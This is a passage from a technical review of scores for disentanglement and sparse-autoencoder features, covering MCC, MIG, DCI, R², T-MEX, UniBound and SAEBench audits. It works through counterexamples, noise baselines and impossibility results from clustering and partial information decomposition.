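Correlation between factors can also lower a perfect encoder's score. Suppose shape and colour are fair coin flips that agree 90 per cent of the time, and each of two codes is an exact copy of one of them. The shape code carries 1 bit about shape and 0.53 bits about colour, only because shape predicts colour. MIG is therefore 0.47, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is $1 - 0.53^2 = 0.72$. In the simulations, MIG for a perfect encoder fell from about 0.8 with independent factors to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99.

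Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, change the requirement. A code may carry information about other factors, but nothing beyond what its own factor already implies. They measure this with two ratios for code $c_i$, factor $z_j$ and input $x$:

$$\text{minimality} = \frac{I(c_i; z_j)}{I(c_i; x)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{I(c_i; z_j)}{I(z_j; x)}.$$

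Minimality is the share of the code's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the code carries. Overall minimality averages each code's minimality for its best factor, and overall sufficiency averages each factor's sufficiency for its best code. Both averages equal 1 for the copied coin flips.

Minimality also falls when a code picks up something outside the list of factors, such as the background, and this requires no background labels. It detects combinations of variables too. Suppose a code records shape and one further bit, colour XOR background, where colour and background are fair coin flips independent of each other and of shape. Given shape, the code carries no information about colour alone or background alone, so it would pass a separate test for each. Its minimality is 0.5, because half of its 2 bits are unrelated to shape.

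In practice, Almudévar and Ortega sort continuous values into bins, and the bins for the factor and the representation must match. If an evaluator sorts a uniform factor into 5 bins and an exact copy of it into 20, minimality is $\log 5/\log 20 = 0.54$ instead of 1.

For imperfect encoders, Almudévar and Ortega's requirements conflict with those of Joshi and colleagues. Take the code $c = \text{shape} + \text{colour}$, which is 0, 1 or 2. When shape and colour are independent coin flips, the code's minimality is 0.33 and its sufficiency 0.50. When the flips agree 90 per cent of the time, the values rise to 0.66 and 0.90. Almudévar and Ortega require such a rise because the code now carries more information about shape, but Joshi and colleagues' correlation property forbids it because the encoder hasn't changed. The correlation property requires a score to depend on the encoder alone, whereas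 Almudévar and Ortega require it to reflect the data too. The higher values are acceptable to someone who will use the code on similar data, but not to someone who plans to change colour and leave shape alone, because the code will respond to colour as strongly as before.

Almudévar and Ortega also trained 36 encoders on each of three image collections, then introduced correlations between factors into the evaluation data. As these grew stronger, sufficiency kept a stable rank correlation with how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from one code, while the rank correlations for other scores dropped. Minimality tracked an existing measure of whether a code responds only to changes in its own factor. These checks are sensible, but sufficiency's good result was to be expected because the prediction task is so close to its definition.

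**Testing for independence.** *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), which uses yes-or-no tests instead of amounts of information. The researcher first writes down a matrix $V$ with a 1 wherever a code is supposed to depend on a factor and a 0 elsewhere. For every pair, the researcher then runs a statistical test of whether the code is independent of the factor once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of entries where the test results differ from $V$, so 0 is best.

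For the 30-degree rotation, $V$ has ones on the diagonal. With enough data, T-MEX is 2 at every correlation below 1, because $c_1$ depends on colour even when shape is known, and $c_2$ depends on shape even when colour is known. MCC for the same codes could be 0.99. Because the researcher states $V$ in advance, T-MEX can also test weaker claims, such as that one code mixes two particular factors.

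Even a correct $V$ rarely gives exactly 0. If each test wrongly reports a dependence with probability at most $\alpha$ and detects a real one with probability at least $\beta$, the expected score is at most

$$\alpha \times (\text{number of zeros in } V) + (1 - \beta) \times (\text{number of ones in } V).$$

With two factors, two codes, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. Yao and colleagues assume a fresh sample for each test, but the bound holds without this assumption because expected values add up even when the tests share data.

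T-MEX doesn't measure how strongly a code mixes factors. Given enough samples, a rotation of one degree gets a score of 2, the same as a rotation of 45 degrees. Carbonneau and colleagues warned against this kind of step function. T-MEX also fails when one factor determines another. If a data set lists a ball's radius and its volume, the radius can't vary once the volume is known, so no test can detect that a code depends on it. Even a perfect encoder would get a T-MEX of 2. Joshi and colleagues mark T-MEX as failing the properties for free factors and surplus codes and as partly meeting the other two.

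### Missing and redundant factors

An encoder that captures the radius loses no information by leaving out the volume, but it does lose information by leaving out the colour. Under the free-factors property, a score must distinguish these cases. Joshi and colleagues tested this property with ten factors, dropping them one by one.

MCC stayed at 1 even when only one of the ten factors was left. This is partly a matter of convention, because the version tested averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the total number of factors would give 0.1, but the score would then also fall when the missing factor was redundant.

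$R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of independent factors dropped. When the missing factor was the cube of another, $R^2$ stayed close to 1. We would expect this for standard normal factors, because a linear probe recovers 60 per cent of the variance of $z^3$ from $z$, which makes the average over ten factors 0.96. When the missing factor depended on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, $R^2$ fell as if information had been lost. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current score detects this kind of redundancy. For $R^2$, this seems to be a limit of the probe rather than the score, because a probe that can multiply two codes would recover the voltage exactly.

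Their results for DCI disentanglement conflict. They prove that it tends to 1 however many factors are missing, but in their experiment it declined steadily. Different conventions could explain this. Suppose the only code is a copy of shape, and in a finite sample the colour probe assigns the code a spurious importance of 0.01. Without rescaling, the importances 1 and 0.01 give a score of 0.92. If the evaluator scales each factor's importances to sum to 1, as in the formula given earlier, the 0.01 becomes 1. The code then seems equally important for both factors, and the score is 0.

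### More codes than factors

Surplus codes are normal in sparse autoencoders, which may have thousands of latents for a handful of labelled concepts. Plain duplicates left all the main scores unchanged, but other surplus codes did not:

- For distributed codes, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many codes as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many. The factors were still fully recoverable, but MCC can credit only one code per factor, as with split latents.
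- For linear mixtures, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the codes were mixtures throughout.
- For bent factors plus blends, $R^2$ collapsed. (The article's table of verdicts counts this as a failure, while the caption of its summary figure still calls $R^2$ robust to surplus codes.)

The rise for linear mixtures is less clearly an error than the other two. Adding a second pair of codes, rotated by 10 degrees, to the running example at 45 degrees raises MCC from 0.707 to 0.985. Every code still mixes shape and colour, but the new pair is almost pure. With many random mixtures, some will lie close to each factor by chance, and a probe can rely on those. The higher score reflects a gain for someone who needs only one good code per factor, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a typical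 code is pure. The same caution applies to the DCI scores in *From Isolation to Entanglement*.

In real autoencoders, adding latents can also make the latents themselves worse. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate a latent, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. The average share fell as autoencoders became wider, both in a family with up to a million latents and across seven types of autoencoder. Scores based only on activating examples don't detect when a latent fails to respond to similar texts. In one autoencoder with a million latents, written descriptions predicted the activity of 1,347 of the studied latents with a score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those latents responded to at most half of the new texts.

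Human raters who didn't know where the texts came from judged that 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from examples that did activate it. They judged the same of 83 per cent of genuine activating examples, so poor imitations probably don't explain the failures. The comparison between widths is weaker, because Tian and colleagues had to discard about half of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79 per cent at a width of a million, mostly because the latents were rare or didn't respond to shortened texts.

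### What pure noise scores

The null encoder returns random numbers, so a score above 0 comes from chance. For MCC, the chance level is easy to estimate. With $n$ samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. MCC picks the best of $m$ codes for each factor, and the largest of $m$ such correlations is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

The estimate assumes many more codes than factors, so that matching one factor hardly reduces the choice for the next.

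Joshi and colleagues simulated pure noise with half as many codes as samples and got an MCC of 0.83. They conclude that the ratio of codes to samples, $m/n$, governs the inflation and that MCC is unreliable once this ratio exceeds about 0.1. Their example of a case above this threshold is a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples.

Their own formula doesn't support the ratio as a general guide. For 4,096 codes and 500 samples the ratio is 8.2, but the formula gives

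$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 8.32}{500}} \approx 0.18.$$

The same ratio can also go with very different chance levels:

| Codes | Samples | Ratio | Chance level by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 500 | 8.2 | 0.18 |

The number of samples matters most, because the formula depends on the number of codes only through its logarithm. The ratio worked in the simulation because the number of codes was small and apparently fixed. The formula values next to the article's results fit ten codes with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples.

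Even so, 0.83 is hard to explain, because ten codes of noise and 20 samples should give an MCC of about 0.4 at most. The article attributes the gap to the formula being loose for small samples, but another cause seems more likely. Joshi and colleagues hold out a fifth of the data for scores that need a trained predictor. If they also computed MCC on that fifth, they would have used only four of the 20 samples. Two unrelated variables measured four times have an average absolute correlation of about 0.5, and choosing the best pairing among ten codes would raise this to roughly 0.8. The article doesn't say whether they computed MCC this way, so this explanation is a guess.

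The advice to report the score of a null encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples is good in any case, and following it makes a threshold for the ratio unnecessary. With 4,096 codes and 500 samples, an MCC of 0.2 is close to what noise would produce, but 0.6 is not.

$R^2$ passed the null test because it was computed on held-out data. A linear probe fitted to 200 samples of 100 noise codes has an average $R^2$ of $100/199 \approx 0.5$ on the data used to fit it.

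### An audit of autoencoder benchmarks

Noise also enters practical benchmarks in other ways, for example through the random choice of texts and latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Two are versions of k-sparse probing, one with 5 data sets and one, called sae-probes, with 113. The automated interpretation score has one language model describe a latent and another predict from the description where the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off the top $N$ latents for an unwanted attribute removes a classifier's reliance on it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the top $N$ latents for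 one class damages the probe for that class more than the probes for related classes.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about $3.9s$ for the difference to be significant at the 95 per cent level.

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
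|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Averaging several runs lowers this threshold, though less than the article states. The article gives $1.6s$ for three runs, but its formula yields $2.3s$.

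In the next test, which followed autoencoders through training, SCR and TPP with the top 500 latents got worse as training went on. Longer training could make some features worse, so the decline alone doesn't prove that the scores are faulty. But both also did badly on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. At the usual setting of ten latents, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the decoder version of MCC. SCR's correlation was 0.65, but it gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents its correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends using neither score, and the evidence for that is strong.

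Sparse probing agreed better with the true features, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features the autoencoder was large enough to learn. But with 16 latents, its accuracy on single features hit a ceiling, exceeding 0.99 for almost every autoencoder while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

None of the six scores distinguished similar autoencoders well. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each and computed 34 measures, counting different settings separately. Only seven differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest for each training seed. A researcher who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be selecting a lucky seed rather than a better variant. These results come from one language model, but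 the noise between repeated tests was similar on three other autoencoders, two of them for different models.

Chanin also damaged a working autoencoder in two ways, by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents and by replacing the weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents about the same.

| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
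| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The top three scores never use the decoder, so they don't change even though every latent now points in the wrong direction. They also stay around 0.7 for random weights, so an accuracy of 0.75 from a new autoencoder may be no better than what random projections achieve. SCR and TPP drop to zero in both cases, so passing this test is not enough to make a score useful.

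### Untrained networks

An autoencoder with random weights still receives a trained model's activations and passes on some of their information, so it is not a null encoder in Joshi and colleagues' sense. The reverse control is to train an autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with models at initialisation and with models whose weights they replaced with random numbers matching the originals in mean and variance. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the input carried no consistent information.

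The score again measured how well a language model could use a written description of a latent to tell where the latent fires. In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the further control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also similar for trained and random networks. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

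Random networks can do this well because they don't erase their input. A given word still produces recognisable activations, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the spread increased in later layers.

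A latent that fires only on one word is easy to describe, so its high score is correct as a measure of how well people can understand it. But the score isn't evidence that the network has learned the concept. Property 4 doesn't cover this case, because it requires a score near 0 only for codes that are independent of the factors, and the codes from a random network depend on the text. Researchers who want a score to reflect learning also have to require that it be clearly higher for the trained network than for the same network with random weights.

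## Which demands can be met together

Joshi and colleagues found that no existing score met all four of their properties. Whether this rules out a better score depends on what kind of finding it is.

In a *proved conflict*, no score can meet all the demands. For example, a compactness score must fall when an added code repeats an existing one, as when $(z_1, z_2)$ becomes $(z_1, z_2, z_1)$, but the surplus-code property requires the score to stay the same. An auditor who cares about both demands therefore needs two scores.

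A *survey result* covers only the scores that someone has checked. Two examples are the table of verdicts from Joshi and colleagues and the earlier finding by Sepliarskaia and colleagues that four of five scores did not measure what they were meant to measure.

The surplus-code property and the demand that a score detect mixing seem to conflict only when the class of allowed transformations is left open. The property requires equal scores for two encoders that recover the same factors up to the same class. Take the codes $(z_1, z_2)$, the mixture $(z_1 + z_2, z_2)$, and the larger set $(z_1, z_2, z_1 + z_2)$. The larger set recovers the factors up to rescaling, so it must score the same as $(z_1, z_2)$. It also recovers them up to an affine map, because that class is wider, so it must score the same as the mixture. The mixture and $(z_1, z_2)$ must then have equal scores, so no score with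 this property could detect mixing. If the evaluator fixes the class as rescaling beforehand, the larger set no longer has to score the same as the mixture.

A single search of preprints returned no general impossibility theorem about feature scores, but that can't rule one out. The well-known theorem by Locatello and colleagues is about learning disentangled codes without labels, not scoring codes against known factors. Narrower proofs exist, such as Karasan's on reference distributions.

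### Invariance to linear maps

Suppose a score satisfies $S(z, Ac) = S(z, c)$ for every invertible matrix $A$. Setting $c = z$ gives

$$S(z, Az) = S(z, z),$$

so every invertible linear mixture of the factors scores the same as the factors themselves. No such score can detect linear mixing, however ingenious its formula.

Invariances also combine. A score that ignores two kinds of change must ignore any sequence of them, which may include changes that nobody meant to allow. Let the factors be a current $i$ and a resistance $r$, both positive, and suppose a score ignores elementwise bending as well as linear maps. Taking logarithms, adding, and taking exponentials gives

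$$(i, r) \to (\ln i, \ln r) \to (\ln i + \ln r, \ln r) \to (ir, r).$$

The score therefore can't distinguish a code for the current from a code for the voltage $ir$.

Conversely, a score can detect any change that isn't a sequence of permitted changes and their inverses. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain all such sequences. A score that gives a representation 1 if its codes equal $t(z)$ for some $t$ in $\mathcal{G}$, and 0 otherwise, ignores every change in $\mathcal{G}$ and drops for every other change. The matching rule can therefore hold for each of the three standard classes. However, this score is a step function, which Carbonneau and colleagues regard as the worst case. Zhang and Sugiyama proved that, for modularity, graded scores can also be perfect only where they should be. The harder conflicts arise when a score must meet several demands and also change gradually.

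### Bending, rotation and network coordinates

A score can be both invariant to bending and sensitive to rotation, as Spearman MCC is. If there are as many codes as factors and all have continuous distributions, bending a code can change only the sign of its rank correlations, so the score stays the same.

A Spearman correlation of 1 or −1 means that the code and the factor have identical or exactly opposite ranks, so the code is a monotone function of that factor. In the running example, a rotated code depends on both factors unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the score is below 1 at all other angles. For jointly normal variables with correlation $r$, the Spearman correlation is $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$. Spearman MCC is therefore 0.983 at 10 degrees, 0.855 at 30 and 0.690 at 45, and cubing the codes changes none of these values.

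A score can also be invariant to network coordinates and sensitive to mixed features, provided the features are transformed along with the coordinates. The codes then keep their values, as the latents of a transformed sparse autoencoder did, so every score computed from factors and codes stays the same. Mixing the features changes the codes but not the layer's activations, and MCC still detects it.

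The demands conflict if features are defined as the fixed coordinates of a residual stream with RMSNorm. Every rotation preserves that model's output, so the score would have to both ignore and detect rotations. No formula can do this, but a different definition of a feature can remove the conflict.

### A jump hidden in the four properties

Two of the four properties conflict with having a gradual score. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss this conflict. The argument for it is original to this report but uses only their definitions.

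Let shape and colour have correlation $\rho$, and let the encoder keep shape and drop colour, so $c = z_1$.

1. If $\rho$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, colour can vary while shape stays fixed. The encoder has lost a free factor, so the free-factors property requires a score below 1.
2. The correlation property requires the same value, say $s$, at every such $\rho$.
3. If $\rho = 1$, colour equals shape. Only one factor varies freely and the encoder recovers it, so the score must be exactly 1.

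The score therefore stays at $s$ as the correlation rises towards 1, even at 0.99999999, and jumps to 1 when the correlation is exactly 1. At a correlation of 0.99999999, if both factors are recorded to two decimals, about 99 objects in 100 have identical entries for shape and colour. Choosing $s$ close to 1 makes the jump small, but it also gives a score close to 1 to an encoder that has lost one of two independent factors. If the correlation property also covers $\rho = 1$, the two properties contradict each other. Joshi and colleagues exclude exact dependence from their definition of correlated factors, so the jump is the fairer reading.

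All four properties can hold together if the score is allowed to be discontinuous. For a claim of recovery up to rescaling, an *exact-copy score* counts a factor as recovered if some code is an exact nonzero multiple of it. The encoder scores 1 if the recovered factors determine all the others, and 0 if they don't. The evaluator has to know the laws that link the factors, such as voltage being current times resistance. Correlation short of 1 doesn't affect whether a code is an exact multiple. Surplus codes don't change which factors count as recovered, and continuous random codes match a factor with probability zero once there are two samples. The survey's finding that every existing score fails therefore doesn't show that the four properties conflict. But the exact-copy score is useless in practice, since noise of one part in a million on every code changes it from 1 to 0.

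A jump doesn't automatically disqualify a score, since linear $R^2$ has one too. With the codes $c_1 = z_1$ and $c_2 = z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$, a linear probe recovers colour as $(c_2 - c_1)/\varepsilon$, so $R^2$ is 1 for every nonzero $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it drops to $(1 + \rho^2)/2$. Noise or a ridge penalty smooths out the jump.

The simplest way to avoid the jump in $\rho$ is to weaken the correlation property. For the encoder that keeps only shape, $R^2$ is $(1 + \rho^2)/2$, which rises smoothly from 0.5 for independent factors to 0.905 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 1 at $\rho = 1$. This rise violates the property as written, which Joshi and colleagues state for every encoder. They mark $R^2$ as meeting it after testing a perfect encoder and a linear mixture, neither of which loses information. But they also note that correlation raises $R^2$ when an encoder drops a factor. If the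 property covered only encoders that lose no information, $R^2$ would satisfy both it and the free-factors property for jointly normal factors and linear encoders.

### Kleinberg's theorem and its escape

Research on clustering went through a similar episode. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a division of the points into groups. He asked for three properties:

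- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow, the groups stay the same.

No function has all three properties when there are at least two points. By richness, the function puts every point in its own group for some distances $d_0$. No two points then share a group, so by consistency the grouping does not change if any of the distances increase. Any other distances $d$ can be multiplied by a constant so that each is at least as large as its counterpart in $d_0$. The function must therefore put every point in its own group for the enlarged distances and, by scale invariance, for $d$ too. It then gives the same grouping for all distances, which contradicts richness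 because richness requires every possible grouping to occur.

Dropping one property makes the others achievable. For three or more points, one rule that satisfies scale invariance and richness links all points that are no further apart than half the largest distance. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives an example of such a rule violating consistency. If three points are all at distance 1 from one another, the threshold is 0.5, so each point is alone. Stretching one distance to 2 raises the threshold to 1, and all three points join, even though the only change moved two separate groups further apart.

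Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, avoided the contradiction by scoring groupings instead of producing them. Their consistency axiom requires only that a grouping's score not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. Their richness axiom requires that every grouping, except those that put all points in one group or each point in its own, have the best score for some set of distances. They added an axiom that the names of the points must not affect the score, and proved that all these axioms can hold together.

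A simple score that satisfies these demands is the smallest distance between points in different groups divided by the largest distance between points in the same group. Rescaling cancels in the ratio, and tightening or separating the groups can't lower it. The score also satisfies richness, because any desired grouping scores highest when all distances within its groups are 1 and all others are 10. That grouping scores 10. Any other either separates two points at distance 1 or joins two at distance 10, so it scores at most 1.

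A four-point example shows why the contradiction disappears. Suppose C and D are 1 apart and all other pairs are 2 apart. The grouping {A}, {B}, {C, D} scores $2/1 = 2$, while {A, B}, {C, D} scores $2/2 = 1$. If A and B move away together until each is 10 from both C and D, the three-group score stays at 2, but the two-group score rises to $10/2 = 5$, the best of any grouping. Kleinberg's consistency would force a function that chose the three groups to keep them. The scoring version allows the best grouping to change because no score fell where the axiom forbids it.

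Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply directly to feature scores, because they rate representations instead of producing them. The theorem is more relevant to a pipeline that selects the sparse autoencoder with the highest score, since someone might demand that the selection stay the same after an improvement. The useful lesson is to replace "must not change" with "must not fall" where possible. If the correlation property required only that a lossy encoder's score not fall as the factors become more strongly correlated, $R^2$ for the shape-only encoder would satisfy it without a jump.

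A constant score satisfies weaker demands that only require a score not to fall, so a condition like richness has to exclude it. Demands can also conflict even when they all concern scores, as Meilă's axioms and the rag-bag constraint do. And a score that ignores linear maps cannot detect linear mixing, however the demands are worded.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Scores that examine codes singly can miss what several codes reveal together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed dividing the information that several sources carry about a target into separate pieces, an approach known as *partial information decomposition*. With two codes there are four pieces:

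- **Unique information**, one piece for each code, is available from that code and not from the other.
- **Redundant information** is available from either code.
- **Synergistic information** is available only from both together, as when shape is the XOR of two random bits.

Write $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the unique pieces, $R$ for the redundant piece and $C$ for the synergistic one. Then

$$I(c_1; z) = R + U_1, \qquad I(c_2; z) = R + U_2, \qquad I(c_1, c_2; z) = R + U_1 + U_2 + C.$$

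These three equations have four unknowns, so determining the split requires a further definition. Researchers have proposed many definitions but haven't agreed on one.

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, avoided choosing one. They compare one code with all the remaining codes, $c_{\neq i}$, treated as a single source. If no piece is negative, the equations alone confine each piece to an interval. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U_1 - U_2$, which can't exceed $U_1$, so the difference in mutual information is a lower bound on the unique information. Their score, UniBound, uses this bound:

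$$\text{UniBound} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(z_j)}\max_i\Big[I(c_i; z_j) - I(c_{\neq i}; z_j)\Big]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. In words, UniBound asks how much more the best code reveals about a factor than all the other codes combined. MIG subtracts only the information in the runner-up, so the two scores agree when there are just two codes.

The codes (shape, colour, shape XOR colour) show the difference. Their MIG was 1. But colour and the XOR together determine shape, so the shape code carries 1 bit about shape and the other two codes together also carry 1 bit. UniBound is therefore 0, as was the knockout score of Mahon and colleagues. The intervals shrink to single values here, with all the information about shape redundant and none unique.

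Tokui and Sato tested MIG and UniBound with a *redundancy attack*, which adds noisy, rotated copies of the original codes. Their calculation uses five standard normal factors and codes that equal the factors plus noise of variance 0.01. Without added information, both scores are 1.63. They exceed 1 because the factors are continuous. As the copies become more accurate, UniBound falls to 0, but MIG falls only to 1.47 because each added code carries little information about any one factor. In a second attack, which hides the factors behind noise stored in extra codes, the two scores fall equally.

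Tokui and Sato also trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on two image collections. On one collection, FactorVAE models had a higher MIG than β-VAE models but a low UniBound, and the intervals showed that they stored factors redundantly over several codes. Another method captured position and size in single codes but spread orientation synergistically across codes. This diagnosis is more useful than a single number because removing redundancy and removing synergy may require different training methods. The attacks are weaker evidence for UniBound, since Tokui and Sato designed the redundancy attack to evade scores that compare codes in pairs.

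UniBound can also be 0 when each code holds different information about a factor. Suppose the factor consists of two independent fair bits and each of two codes stores one of them. Both codes carry the same amount of information about the factor, so UniBound is 0, which is right for a score of compactness. But each code's unique information could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, and narrowing that range requires a further axiom.

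### Where the decomposition breaks down

An obvious candidate for that axiom is the *identity axiom*, under which the redundant information that two sources carry about the pair they form equals their mutual information. For the two independent bits, this gives 0 bits of redundancy, so each code has 1 unique bit. Williams and Beer's own measure gives 1 bit of redundancy because it compares the amount of information each source reveals, regardless of its content.

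Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that with three sources this axiom conflicts with two others. One is that no piece is negative. The other is Williams and Beer's set of rules for redundancy: the order of the sources doesn't matter, a single source's redundancy is its mutual information, and adding a source can't increase redundancy.

The XOR codes are again the counterexample. Let the target be all three codes together. Any two determine the third, so the target contains 2 bits. The codes in each pair are independent, so by the identity axiom they have no redundancy about the pair. Each pair determines the whole target, so its two codes have no redundancy about the target either. But each code carries 1 bit about the target, so without redundancy the three codes would carry 3 bits about a target that contains only 2.

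Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, showed that the conflict arises under weaker assumptions. It requires the identity axiom only for independent sources, doesn't require the rule about adding a source, and holds for three or more sources. They also pointed out an unstated assumption, that relabelling the target's values changes nothing.

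Their main theorem holds for two or more sources. It combines non-negative pieces and invariance to relabelling with a *chain rule*, under which redundancy about a two-part target equals redundancy about one part plus redundancy about the other once the first is known. Let two of the sources be shape and colour, and let the target be the pair (shape, XOR). Starting with shape gives 0 bits, because colour carries no information about shape, and once shape is known, the shape source adds no information about the XOR. Starting with the XOR gives 0 bits for the XOR, but once it is known, each source alone determines shape, which adds 1 bit of redundancy. The total is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on the order of the parts.

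In each of these theorems, any two of the three requirements can be met together, so a designer must choose which to give up. Matthias and colleagues consider invariance to relabelling the least negotiable. Others give up the rule that the pieces sum to the total. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems of three sources that have identical pieces but different totals, so under the paper's axioms, no formula can recover the total from the pieces. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) changes the summation rule for the three-source case. Matthias and colleagues count that rule as part of the definition, because without it the pieces wouldn't have their intended meaning.

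These proved conflicts concern complete decompositions, which a feature score need not be. The three-source theorem does not affect UniBound, which always compares two sources and whose bounds need only the summation rule and non-negative pieces. The chain-rule theorem matters to anyone who wants exact amounts of redundancy and then divides a factor such as colour into hue and brightness, since the parts may not add up to the whole. Both theorems apply to an auditor who wants to know which groups of codes share which information. The auditor also faces a practical obstacle, because the number of pieces grows from 18 for three codes to 166 for four and 7,579 for five.

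### Demands against scores

In the table, MIG and UniBound use exact mutual information, and MCC is averaged over matched pairs. DCI disentanglement uses a least-squares linear probe with absolute weights as importances, choosing the smallest weights when several solutions fit equally well. The sparse probe uses one latent per concept. P marks an entry based on a proof or an exact counterexample, M marks one based on simulations, and a question mark means unknown. For rotation and splitting, "yes" refers to the worked examples.

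| Demand | Pearson MCC | Spearman MCC | Linear $R^2$ | DCI disent. | MIG | UniBound | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending single codes leaves it unchanged | no, P | yes, P | no, P | no, P | yes, P | yes, P | yes, P |
| Rotating a perfect representation lowers it | yes, P | yes, P | no, P | yes, P | yes, P | yes, P | yes, P |
| Splitting a concept lowers it | yes, P | yes, P | no, P | no, P | yes, P | yes, P | yes, P |
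| Correlation between factors never affects it | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P |
| It is 1 exactly when no free factor is missing | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | no, P |
| Adding codes to a perfect representation keeps it perfect | yes, P | yes, P | yes, P | no, P | no, P | no, P | yes, P |
| Pure noise scores about 0 | no, P | no, M | yes, M | partly, M | partly, M | ? | no, P |

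All seven scores are also invariant to function-preserving changes of network coordinates when the features move with them.

Several entries for DCI disentanglement need their own counterexamples:

- **Bending:** rotating the factors by 30 degrees and then cubing the first code lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.03.
- **Correlation:** the codes $(z_1, z_2^3)$ score 1 when the factors are independent but 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9, because the colour probe then relies mostly on the shape code.
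- **Free factors:** a single code for shape scores 0 when colour equals shape, since the code matters equally for both factors, but the demand requires 1.
- **Added codes:** adding $z_1 + z_2$ to the perfect codes $(z_1, z_2)$ lowers the score from 1 to 0.06. A lasso probe would ignore the extra code and keep the score at 1.

The "yes" for $R^2$ under added codes differs from the finding of Joshi and colleagues, who saw $R^2$ collapse when they added blends to bent factors. With a linear probe and unlimited data, extra codes can't lower $R^2$, because the probe can give them zero weight. The collapse must therefore come from fitting the probe to a limited sample or from using a different probe.

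The demands about correlation and free factors can be met together, since the exact-copy score meets both, but every existing score fails them. Any score that meets both must jump as the correlation reaches 1, and a designer who wants to avoid the jump has to weaken one of the two demands.
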